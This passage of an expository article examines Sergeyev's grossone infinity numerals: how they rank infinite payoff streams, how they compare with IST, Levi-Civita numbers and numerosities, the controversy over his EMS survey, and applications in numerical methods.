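(L + 1)² = L² + 2L + 1 < L² + 3L < L² + 4L + 4 = (L + 2)²

the square root lies between L + 1 and L + 2. Rounded down, it is L + 1, which is odd, and the stream totals 1.

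The same thing happens with small numbers. If L is 6, the two choices are 36 and 54, both multiples of 6. There are six squares up to 36 and seven up to 54, because 49 is included.

So the stream is better than nothing for one permitted value of ① and worse for another. The table compares the methods on this stream and three earlier pairs.

| Pair | Overtaking | Hyperreal sum to ω, one ultrafilter | Grossone |
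|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 1, ...) and (1, 1, 1, ...) | first better | first better | first better |
| (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) | no winner | first better or tie | tie |
| (1, −2, 3, −4, ...) and (0, 0, 0, ...) | no winner | depends on the ultrafilter | second better |
| Payoffs at the squares and (0, 0, 0, ...) | no winner | depends on the ultrafilter | undecided |

Sergeyev could settle the last row by adding an axiom that √① is an even whole number. Other streams would remain undecided, and a theorem about rankings shows that this is unavoidable.

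### No explicit rule ranks every pair

A ranking is complete if, for any two streams, it ranks one above the other or treats them as equally good. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings satisfying Strong Pareto and Finite Anonymity exist. These two requirements rank one stream above another if rearranging finitely many of the first stream's payoffs makes it at least as good as the second in every period and better in at least one. Svensson extends these comparisons to a complete ranking using a lemma that depends on the axiom of choice.

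Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, proved that this dependence is unavoidable, and Luc Lauwers and Ram Sewak Dubey reached similar results in a different way. Ord summarises these results as showing that any ranking that satisfies both requirements is either incomplete or requires the axiom of choice.

Zame draws all the payoffs of two streams at random between 0 and 1 and assumes, for contradiction, that the ranking is regular enough for "the first stream is better" to have a probability. Finite Anonymity implies that rearranging finitely many payoffs never changes whether the first stream is better, so by the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law this probability is 0 or 1. By symmetry, "the second stream is better" has the same probability. Both cannot have probability 1, so both have probability 0, and the two streams tie with probability 1.

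Some stream s must then tie with almost every other stream. Zame takes a group that contains more than half of all streams and raises every payoff in it by a small amount, which shrinks from period to period so that the payoffs stay below 1. He shows that the improved streams also make up more than half of all streams. Almost every stream in the original group ties with s, so its improved version must be better than s. But almost all of the improved streams must also tie with s, which is a contradiction.

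Any complete ranking is so irregular that "the first stream is better" has no probability. The ordinary axioms of set theory, with only the weak form of choice used in most of analysis and economics, cannot prove that anything so irregular exists. Zame concludes that nobody can explicitly describe such a ranking. Dubey and Laguzzi (2020), in *Social welfare relations and irregular sets*, show that complete rankings need even more of the axiom of choice than irregular sets of this kind do. The irregularity remains even if the only payoffs allowed are 0 and 1.

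In a correction also titled *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen identify an error in a different part of Zame's paper. Zame had claimed that every complete ranking of this kind must treat almost all pairs as tied. They give a counterexample in which almost no pairs tie, and confirm that his other theorems are correct. So a complete ranking need not have many ties, but we still cannot write one down.

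The Infinite Unit Axiom is explicit and does not use the axiom of choice. Its totals satisfy Strong Pareto and Finite Anonymity, so by the theorem the ranking must be incomplete. Adding axioms about ① would settle more pairs, but we could not know that any list we wrote out settled all of them.

To settle every comparison, we would have to decide, for every set of natural numbers, whether ① belongs to it when we extend the set to infinite numbers. ① belongs to the even numbers by Divisibility, but it may or may not belong to the squares, or to the numbers that begin with the digit 1. The answers would also have to satisfy exactly the rules of an ultrafilter, such as the rule that ① belongs to exactly one of any set and its complement. Grossone therefore avoids ultrafilters only as long as these questions stay open.

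Sergeyev could reply that ① has a definite value and that our numerals are too weak to show whether ⌊√①⌋ is odd. The ranking would then be complete, but nobody could say how it ranks the stream that pays at the squares. Ord faces the same choice with hyperreal numbers between a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked and one he calls "ineffable" and "arbitrary".

The gap does not affect many practical comparisons. A policy that eventually stays ahead wins by every method in the table. Two programmes like A and B, with steady payments and one-off bonuses, can be undecided only if the lead keeps switching between them.

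### Why this infinite number

Ord admits he has no principled reason to sum up to ω rather than to some other infinite number. He suggests finding a reason, moving to a number system in which one infinite number is special, or choosing a unit by decree, as people once did when they defined the metre by a platinum rod, though any other rod would have worked as well.

Sergeyev's *Some paradoxes of Infinity revisited* takes ① to be the number of natural numbers and therefore the last of them, so a sum over all periods has to stop there. This would settle where the sum stops if only one infinite number satisfied the axiom, but many do.

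The comparison with the metre works better. If we replace ① with 2①, programme A's lead over programme B changes from 0.5① − 100 to ① − 100, which is still positive. Defining the metre by a longer rod changes a table's length in metres, but not which of two tables is longer. Likewise, the choice of infinite number does not matter when every permitted number gives the same ranking.

The choice of rod matters for the stream that pays at the squares. It also matters for (1, −2, 3, −4, ...) if we give up Divisibility and allow numbers such as ① + 1. No choice of rod reverses a comparison between two tables.

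### Payoffs at infinite dates

Ord also worries about spillover. A sum up to ω includes every finite period, but so does a sum up to ω/2. The periods between ω/2 and ω then seem not to belong in the total, and there is no smallest infinite number at which to stop. With grossone, half the total of (1, 1, 1, ...) comes from the periods after grossone/2, and half the value of the St. Petersburg game comes from the corresponding tosses.

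Sergeyev's *A new applied approach for executing computations with infinite and infinitesimal quantities* (2012) includes infinite numbers such as ①/2 in the familiar set of natural numbers, so period ①/2 belongs to the endless future just as period 2 does.

Suppose a stream pays 1 in every period up to ①/2 and −2 in every period after that. Its grossone total is ①/2 − 2 × ①/2 = −①/2, which makes it infinitely worse than nothing. This is hard to accept, because everyone who lives at a finite date, however late, gets 1 instead of 0. If the future includes infinitely distant dates, the ranking is correct, just as fifty good years followed by fifty terrible ones can be worse than nothing. If every date is finite, the stream is (1, 1, 1, ...), and the ranking is badly wrong.

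Infinite dates solve one of the problems Ord raises. If a world produces ω units of well-being in every period, its total over ω periods should be ω × ω = ω². But the stream (1, 3, 5, ...) also totals ω², because the first n odd numbers add up to n². Ord points out that this stream is worse than the first world at every time, so the tie violates Strong Pareto.

In Sergeyev's version, the payoff in period n is 2n − 1, which is smaller than the other stream's ① up to period ①/2 and larger from the next period on. The two streams tie because the second makes up in the later half what it lost in the earlier half. Similarly, over 100 periods, a stream that pays 100 each time and one that pays 1, 3, 5, ..., 199 both total 10,000. Strong Pareto does not apply, but only because the periods in the later half have infinite numbers.

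Whether the infinite dates are harmless depends on the pair of streams. If one stream overtakes another, it already leads at every finite date past some point, and its lead at ① only extends that. The finite dates alone would give the same verdict, and the infinite ones are a way of writing it down. If the finite dates don't settle the comparison, as with (1, −2, 3, −4, ...), the verdict depends entirely on the number of the last period. These are also the verdicts that depend on Divisibility, so the two worries affect the same pairs.

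### What totals add to a ranking

Ord recommends the overtaking criterion to anyone who only wants to rank streams, since it is simpler, but totals also show how much better one stream is than another.

The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1979 that life could continue forever on a finite amount of energy by hibernating for longer and longer periods. Suppose that it is awake only in periods 1, 2, 4, 8, ..., with a payoff of 1 in each. Its total is then ⌊log₂ ①⌋ + 1, compared with ① if it never hibernates. People usually regard the two futures as equally valuable, because both contain infinitely many good years. The overtaking criterion ranks the future without hibernation higher, and by the grossone totals its advantage is enormous. Even a million hibernating civilisations together have a smaller total than one that never hibernates, because a million times log₂ ① is still an infinitesimal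 fraction of ①.

We can also divide the total by the number of periods. The ordinary long-run average of both (1, 1, 1, ...) and (0, 1, 1, ...) is 1. With grossone, the second average is (① − 1)/① = 1 − 1/①, so it still reflects the missing payoff. Ord compares this difference to the dynamic range of a camera. The ordinary total is like an overexposed photograph, and the ordinary average is like a dark filter that hides detail in the shadows.

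Totals are also convenient when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a research project costs 1,000 now and has a probability p of letting a country switch from programme B to programme A. Its expected gain is p(0.5① − 100) − 1,000, which is positive for any positive real p. The overtaking criterion can give the same answer, but we would have to write out the expected payoff in every period for each new gamble.

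Ord discusses the objection that hyperreal totals are "asymptotics in disguise", meaning that they only restate how fast the partial sums grow. The objection applies equally to grossone, where the total 0.5① − 100 is the partial-sum formula 0.5n − 100 with ① in place of n. Ord accepts much of the objection but replies that irrational numbers are also sequences in disguise. We could avoid π by saying that the areas of polygons with more and more sides approach a limit, but mathematics would be much more cumbersome.

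The reply is fair for streams whose comparison settles on one answer, just as the areas of the polygons approach one number whichever sequence of polygons we use. The partial sums of (1, −2, 3, −4, ...) have no such limit. Stopping at an even period gives a different total from stopping at an odd one, and writing the result as −①/2 hides that difference.

Totals also do not help with infinite goods that have no parts to add up. If we assign the value ① to an eternal reward that arrives all at once, we are claiming that it is exactly as good as receiving 1 in every period forever. Ord makes the same point about the hyperreal numbers, which include such values but do not show which one to assign.

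## Whether grossone is a new theory, and how mathematicians received it

Hyperreal sums up to ω! yield every comparison of payoff streams that Divisibility adds to the overtaking criterion. Gutman and colleagues argue more broadly that whatever is consistent in Sergeyev's theory already follows from internal set theory (IST), and that grossone therefore cannot lead to any new result.

### The subsumption argument

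If we define ① as the factorial ν!, every axiom in the critics' cleaned-up version of Sergeyev's theory is easy to prove in IST, so we can turn any proof from those axioms into an almost identical proof in IST. Because IST is a conservative extension of ordinary set theory, any result about ordinary objects that we can prove with ① can also be proved without it.

For example, programme A's lead over programme B is 0.5① − 100 in Sergeyev's notation and 0.5ν! − 100 in IST. Both lead to the result that A stays ahead after period 200, which we can prove without infinite numbers.

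The argument is sound for the version they formalise. But they also claim that IST covers any consistent part of Sergeyev's system, and checking one list of axioms doesn't establish that. Montagna, Simi and Sorbi's theories are also consistent, but in them ① + 1 = ① and ① is not a factorial. The broader claim still holds in a weak sense, because every consistent first-order theory has a model in ordinary set theory. Peano arithmetic has such a model too, and nobody considers it worthless for that reason.

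Gutman and colleagues also conclude that algorithmic problems, such as comparing two grossone numerals, can only be harder in Sergeyev's theory than in IST. They count an algorithm as a solution only if it comes with a proof that it works, and Sergeyev's theory is weaker, so it has fewer proofs. But programmers can also rely on proofs in IST, and an algorithm proved correct there will run equally well on the Infinity Computer.

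### What "new" means for a method of calculation

IST proves nothing new about ordinary objects. In *Independence of the grossone-based infinity methodology from non-standard analysis*, Sergeyev quotes the logician Martin Davis, who wrote a textbook on non-standard analysis, as saying that, apart from theorems linking standard and non-standard analysis, "all the results we obtain can be proved by standard methods". So a lack of new theorems doesn't make grossone worse than IST. The critics' better point is that Nelson's principles, especially Transfer, are powerful tools for finding proofs, and Sergeyev offers nothing comparable.

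Sergeyev mainly wants to calculate, however. John Napier's logarithms, published in 1614, let astronomers multiply by adding, although they contained no new theorem about multiplication. By that standard, grossone is new if it makes some calculations faster, more accurate or easier than earlier methods did. Judging this means comparing it with other ways of calculating with infinite numbers, some of them much older than IST.

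### Levi-Civita fields

Tullio Levi-Civita introduced the closest rival to grossone in the 1890s. His numbers are sums of powers of an infinitesimal, ε, with real coefficients and rational exponents. A sum can have infinitely many terms, as long as only finitely many exponents lie below any given bound. To compare two numbers, we subtract one from the other and look at the sign of the term with the lowest exponent.

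If we write ε for ①⁻¹, the numeral 2① + 100 becomes 2ε⁻¹ + 100, and adding, multiplying and comparing work as they do with grossone. Division works better with Levi-Civita numbers, because no grossone numeral with finite exponents equals 1/(① − 1), but the corresponding Levi-Civita number is exactly ε + ε² + ε³ + .... A computer has to cut the sum off in either system.

Software for Levi-Civita numbers also predates grossone. Khodr Shamseddine and Martin Berz published theory for such software in 1996, as Mikhail Katz, one of the four critics, points out in Mathematical Reviews. Sergeyev's 2017 survey *Numerical infinities and infinitesimals* cites a 1992 paper by Berz on calculating derivatives with such software, published 11 years before Sergeyev introduced ①. The web calculator Inf also uses these numbers.

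Sergeyev (2013), in *Solving ordinary differential equations on the Infinity Computer*, lists several differences between his system and Levi-Civita's. Levi-Civita allowed only rational exponents, did not distinguish numbers from numerals, and used a generic infinitesimal with no connection to the size of any set. The limit on exponents makes no difference to a machine that stores them as floating-point numbers, because all of those are rational. The connection to sets is a real difference, since nothing in Levi-Civita's system determines whether 1/ε is a whole number. But the Infinity Computer never uses this connection, which matters only for counting infinite sets, where the main rival is the theory of numerosities.

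### Numerosities

Benci and Mauro Di Nasso published *Numerosities of labelled sets* in 2003, the year Sergeyev introduced grossone. Katz thinks Sergeyev took most of his explanatory comparisons from their work. Benci and Di Nasso explain how to measure a set much more precisely than Sergeyev does, whoever had the idea first.

They label each member of a set with a whole number, so that only finitely many members share any label. They then count the members with labels up to 1, up to 2, up to 3 and so on. For the natural numbers, labelled by themselves, the counts are 1, 2, 3, ..., and this sequence represents the infinite size α. For pairs of natural numbers, we can use the larger number as the label, so (3, 8) gets the label 8. There are n² pairs with labels up to n, so the counts are 1, 4, 9, ..., and the set has size α², while Sergeyev gives its size as ①².

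In numerosity theory, an ultrafilter determines when two sequences of counts represent the same size. Every set of natural numbers then has a size, even the set of numbers that begin with the digit 1, but that size can depend on the ultrafilter. Grossone does not determine such sizes. Numerosity theory also keeps the ordinary natural numbers, which have no last member.

Sergeyev's idea belongs to an existing field of research. In a lecture on the philosophy of mathematics, Ternullo treats non-standard numbers, numerosities and grossone together as alternatives to Cantor's way of measuring infinity.

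### Kauffman's generic number

Louis Kauffman, a leading topologist, uses Sergeyev's symbol but reads ① as a large finite number that nobody specifies. In zbMATH he explains this reading with a formula from school algebra:

1 + x + x² + ... + xᴺ = (xᴺ⁺¹ − 1)/(x − 1)

The formula 1 + x + x² + … + xᴺ = (xᴺ⁺¹ − 1)/(x − 1) holds for every positive whole number N and every x except 1. If x is 1/2, the sum is 2 − 1/2ᴺ. Sergeyev puts an infinite number in place of N, so 1/2ᴺ becomes an infinitesimal. Kauffman leaves N finite and unspecified, so 1/2ᴺ is a number we can make as small as we like. He compares this with early twentieth-century calculus textbooks, in which an infinitesimal was a variable whose limit is zero. He credits Sergeyev with an original route back to this way of calculating, but finds nothing new in it except a notation for a large number.

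He also notes that, unlike a finite number, ① starts an endless countdown in Sergeyev's version of ℕ: ①, ① − 1, ① − 2, .... Cantor's infinite ordinal numbers do not allow endless descents, so ① is not one of them. Kauffman compares it with the infinite numbers of Robinson and John Conway, who invented the surreal numbers.

Sergeyev cites Kauffman's work to place his own approach in the history of ideas about infinity. Gutman and colleagues object to this, quoting Kauffman's comment on the website MathOverflow: "There is no need to invoke any new concepts about infinity."

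Kauffman's reading also weakens their own claim that Sergeyev's scheme seems workable entirely because of Robinson's insights. School algebra is enough for most grossone calculations, and Levi-Civita's numbers are about 70 years older than Robinson's. We need Robinson's or Nelson's theory only to treat ① as an infinite whole number that obeys the usual laws, as in a sum of ① terms.

| Version | Infinite unit | Size of the set of even numbers | What the unit rests on |
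|---|---|---|---|
| Levi-Civita's numbers | 1/ε | none | explicit sums of powers |
| Numerosities | α | usually α/2 | an ultrafilter |
| Gutman and Kutateladze's model | ν! | ν!/2 | the axioms of IST |
| Lolli's axioms | ① | ①/2 | Peano arithmetic with ① added |
| Kauffman's reading | an unspecified finite number | half of it, rounded down | ordinary whole numbers |

### Sergeyev's case for independence

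Sergeyev replies that grossone and non-standard analysis are different philosophies of mathematics that do not conflict. Robinson wanted to show that Leibniz's infinitesimals could meet modern standards of rigour, and he succeeded. Sergeyev wants one set of numerals for everything mathematicians now use ∞, ω and ℵ₀ for, and a machine that calculates with them. He also wants mathematicians to state the accuracy of their notation, as physicists state the accuracy of their instruments.

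These different aims justify a different notation and different software, but the underlying mathematics could still be the same, just as an accountant and a physicist use the same arithmetic for different purposes.

His argument that ① is a particular number is stronger, because ①/2 is the number of even numbers, whereas 1/ε is not the size of any particular set. This distinguishes grossone from Levi-Civita's numbers, but not from α in Benci and Di Nasso's theory, which has the same meaning as ①.

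Sergeyev's comparison with constructivism is a good reply to the claim that a weaker theory adds nothing. Constructivists accept fewer forms of proof than other mathematicians, so in one standard version of constructivism every theorem is also a traditional theorem, but their proofs are still worth having. Suppose we want two irrational numbers a and b for which aᵇ is rational. A traditional proof starts with √2 to the power √2. If this number is rational, then √2 and √2 are a suitable pair. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives 2, so this number and √2 are a suitable pair. The proof shows that a pair exists but not which one it is. A constructivist can give a specific pair, √2 and log₂ 9, because √2 to the power log₂ 9 is 3.

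A constructive proof therefore contains information that a traditional proof may lack. A grossone proof contains no such information, since replacing ① with ν! gives the same formula in IST. So the comparison shows that a weaker theory can be valuable, but not that grossone is.

Sergeyev's strongest remaining argument is that grossone is simple. He quotes Lolli's opinion that it "is simpler than non standard enlargements in its conception". People can learn to calculate with ① in an afternoon, without knowing about ultrafilters or standard sets. Levi-Civita's numbers and Kauffman's reading have the same advantage.

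### The continuum hypothesis

Sergeyev made his most ambitious claims in the 2017 survey, about the continuum hypothesis and the Riemann hypothesis. He writes that both are hard because mathematicians study them with weak numeral systems, not because of their nature.

Cantor's continuum hypothesis is that no set is larger than the set of natural numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers, if we compare sizes by one-to-one matching. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the usual axioms of set theory, if consistent, can neither refute nor prove it.

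With grossone sizes, the question becomes easy. The natural numbers have ① members and the integers 2① + 1. Sergeyev counts 2^① binary numerals for the real numbers from 1 up to, but not including, 2. Since 2① + 1 lies between ① and 2^①, the set of integers is of intermediate size. Katz gives a shorter argument in Mathematical Reviews. By Postulate 3, the nonzero real numbers are fewer than all the real numbers but still more numerous than the natural numbers. He thinks this remark could replace the survey's ten pages on the subject.

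Neither example answers Cantor's question, because the integers can be paired one to one with the natural numbers, and the real numbers without zero can be paired one to one with all the real numbers. Better numerals don't help either, since Gödel and Cohen's results are about what follows from the axioms. In the Cosmos article *Infinite paper no jest, say angry mathematicians*, Gutman objects that in Sergeyev's work famous problems "are replaced by their primitive counterparts", which fairly describes this case.

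Katz writes that Sergeyev claims to have refuted the hypothesis, while Kutateladze (2018), in *Sergeyev-gate*, writes that Sergeyev claims to have solved it. The survey's abstract more cautiously offers a more accurate view of the objects involved and a changed perception of the problem.

### The Riemann zeta function

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function. For s greater than 1,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + ...

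Riemann extended the function to complex numbers s for which this sum diverges. In 1859 he conjectured that, apart from the negative even integers, the function is zero only at points whose real part is 1/2.

Sergeyev replaces the endless sum in the definition of the zeta function with a sum of a definite infinite number of terms. This changes the function wherever the original sum diverges. At s = 1/2, the first n terms add up to about 2√n − 1.46, while ζ(1/2) is about −1.46. With ① terms, the sum has the infinite part 2√①, which is not in ζ(1/2).

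The same difference affects the zeros. The zeta function is zero near s = 1/2 + 14.13i. At that point the sum of the first n terms has absolute value about √n/14.1, so the sum over ① terms is infinitely large instead of zero. The zeros of Sergeyev's sums therefore do not show where the zeros of the zeta function lie. According to Katz, Sergeyev ends his discussion by remarking that the zeros of the partial sums need not have real part 1/2, relying on three papers by other people, the oldest from 1966. Kauffman, too, found no new insight into either problem.

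### Two disputed publications

The first public dispute was about Sergeyev's note on Olympic medals, which appeared in *The Mathematical Intelligencer* in 2015. Gutman and colleagues write that an editor of the journal asked some of them for a response that summer, because editors there regarded the note as pseudoscience and had not known about it before publication. The journal then rejected five versions of their reply, although at least one referee was favourable. *Foundations of Science* eventually published the reply, and published Sergeyev's answer in July 2018.

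By then the larger dispute had begun over Sergeyev's 102-page survey, which *EMS Surveys in Mathematical Sciences*, a journal of the European Mathematical Society, published online in November 2017. A month later the editorial board unanimously dissociated itself from the decision to accept it. In its *Statement of the editorial board*, the board called the acceptance "a serious mistake" and explained that the journal had processed the paper without the board's knowledge. Both editors-in-chief, identified in Retraction Watch's *Editors-in-chief of math journal resign over controversial paper* as Nicola Bellomo and Simon Salamon, took responsibility and resigned.

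Pavel Exner, the society's president, asked Sergeyev to retract the survey. Sergeyev refused, and a spokesperson for the journal told Retraction Watch that a retraction was unlikely. The survey stayed in the journal, in the same issue as the board's statement.

Sergeyev blamed a decade-long campaign by rival mathematicians, according to Cosmos. Gutman and Kutateladze had been criticising his work since 2008, but the board's complaint about its own procedures does not depend on their criticism. The board did not identify any mathematical error, so the case against the content depends on the reviews.

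### The reviews of the survey

Katz was hardly a neutral reviewer, because he had already written against grossone with Gutman and others. But one of his objections is easy to check. He argues in Mathematical Reviews that Sergeyev never defines a derivative and uses two incompatible rules for calculating one.

In a 2011 paper, Sergeyev calculated the derivative of x³ at x = 5 with his usual step of ①⁻¹:

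(5 + ①⁻¹)³ = 125 + 75①⁻¹ + 15①⁻² + ①⁻³

The derivative is the coefficient of ①⁻¹, which is 75. Katz reads the general rule as multiplying the change in the function by ① and keeping the largest term. In the survey, Sergeyev gives the derivative of ①⁻¹x² + ①x at x = ① as ① + 2. The 2011 rule produces ① + 2 + ①⁻² and keeps only the largest term, ①.

Changing the rule to drop only the infinitesimal part gives ① + 2 as required, but the changed rule fails for x³ at x = ①. The usual derivative, 3x², gives 3①², whereas the change multiplied by ① is 3①² + 3 + ①⁻². The extra 3 appears because a step of ①⁻¹ is too large when x is infinite. A step of ①⁻³ would leave only an infinitesimal error. Ordinary functions at finite points don't have this problem, so the Infinity Computer's usual calculations are unaffected. But without a definition, nobody can tell in general which step is small enough.

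Kauffman's review carries more weight as a judgment of the whole, because he had published his own work using Sergeyev's notation and says what he likes about it. He still attributes the survey's faults to its lack of logical foundations. In 2015, the logician Joel David Hamkins saw "very little that is new in this topic", as Gutman and colleagues report.

### Applications and recognition

Researchers in applied mathematics have been much more receptive. The web page *Analysis of the grossbit phenomenon* calls for a boycott of journals that keep publishing Sergeyev's work on grossone. It lists ten such journals, most in optimisation and numerical computation.

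In his 2013 paper on differential equations, Sergeyev uses Euler's method, which moves forward in small steps and follows the current slope in each one. With steps of ①⁻¹, a program can extract derivatives of the solution without manipulating formulas. For y′ = y with y = 1 at x = 0, whose solution is eˣ, the first two steps give 1 + ①⁻¹ and 1 + 2①⁻¹ + ①⁻². Subtracting twice the first value from the second and adding the starting value gives ①⁻², whose coefficient, 1, is the second derivative at 0. A third step gives the third derivative similarly.

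The program can then approximate the solution by 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6. At x = 0.1 this gives 1.105167, and the correct value is 1.105171. A single ordinary Euler step of 0.1 gives 1.1. The method needs only the rule for the slope, which can be code written by someone else if that code accepts grossone numerals.

Sergeev and Kvasov (2025), in *Numerical optimization methods using grossone-based infinity computing*, review optimisation methods, including one that uses infinite penalties (Sergeev is another spelling of Sergeyev). Suppose we want to minimise x² subject to x = 1. We can drop the condition and instead minimise x² + c(x − 1)², where the second term penalises any x other than 1. The minimum is at x = c/(c + 1). With c = 100, x is 0.990, which is slightly wrong, and a very large finite c can cause rounding errors. With c = ①, x is 1 − 1/(① + 1), whose finite part is exactly 1.

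Both methods would work equally well with Levi-Civita's ε. They are useful calculations, but they do not depend on what ① counts, so they do not support Sergeyev's claims about infinite sets.

Sergeyev has also received several honours for this work, including the Pythagoras International Prize from the Italian city of Crotone and the region of Calabria in 2010, and the Khwarizmi International Award from Iran's science ministry in 2017. By 2018 he had given invited lectures and tutorials on grossone at more than 60 international congresses. This recognition shows real interest, mostly outside mathematical logic, but it does not resolve Katz's question about derivatives.

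Supporters of grossone have produced most of the recent work. In 2025 Sergeyev and colleagues published a Python library for grossone arithmetic, which makes the method easier for outsiders to test. In September 2026 *SIAM News*, the newspaper of the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics, carried an article by Louis D'Alotto and Dmitri Kvasov on what a stronger mathematical language can reveal about computation and infinite sets. Both use grossone in their own research. Lolli, who gave grossone a sound axiomatic basis in 2015, returned to its philosophy in 2025. He found a mixture of realism, formalism and finitism in Sergeyev's approach, and points that still needed clarification 22 years after Sergeyev introduced it.
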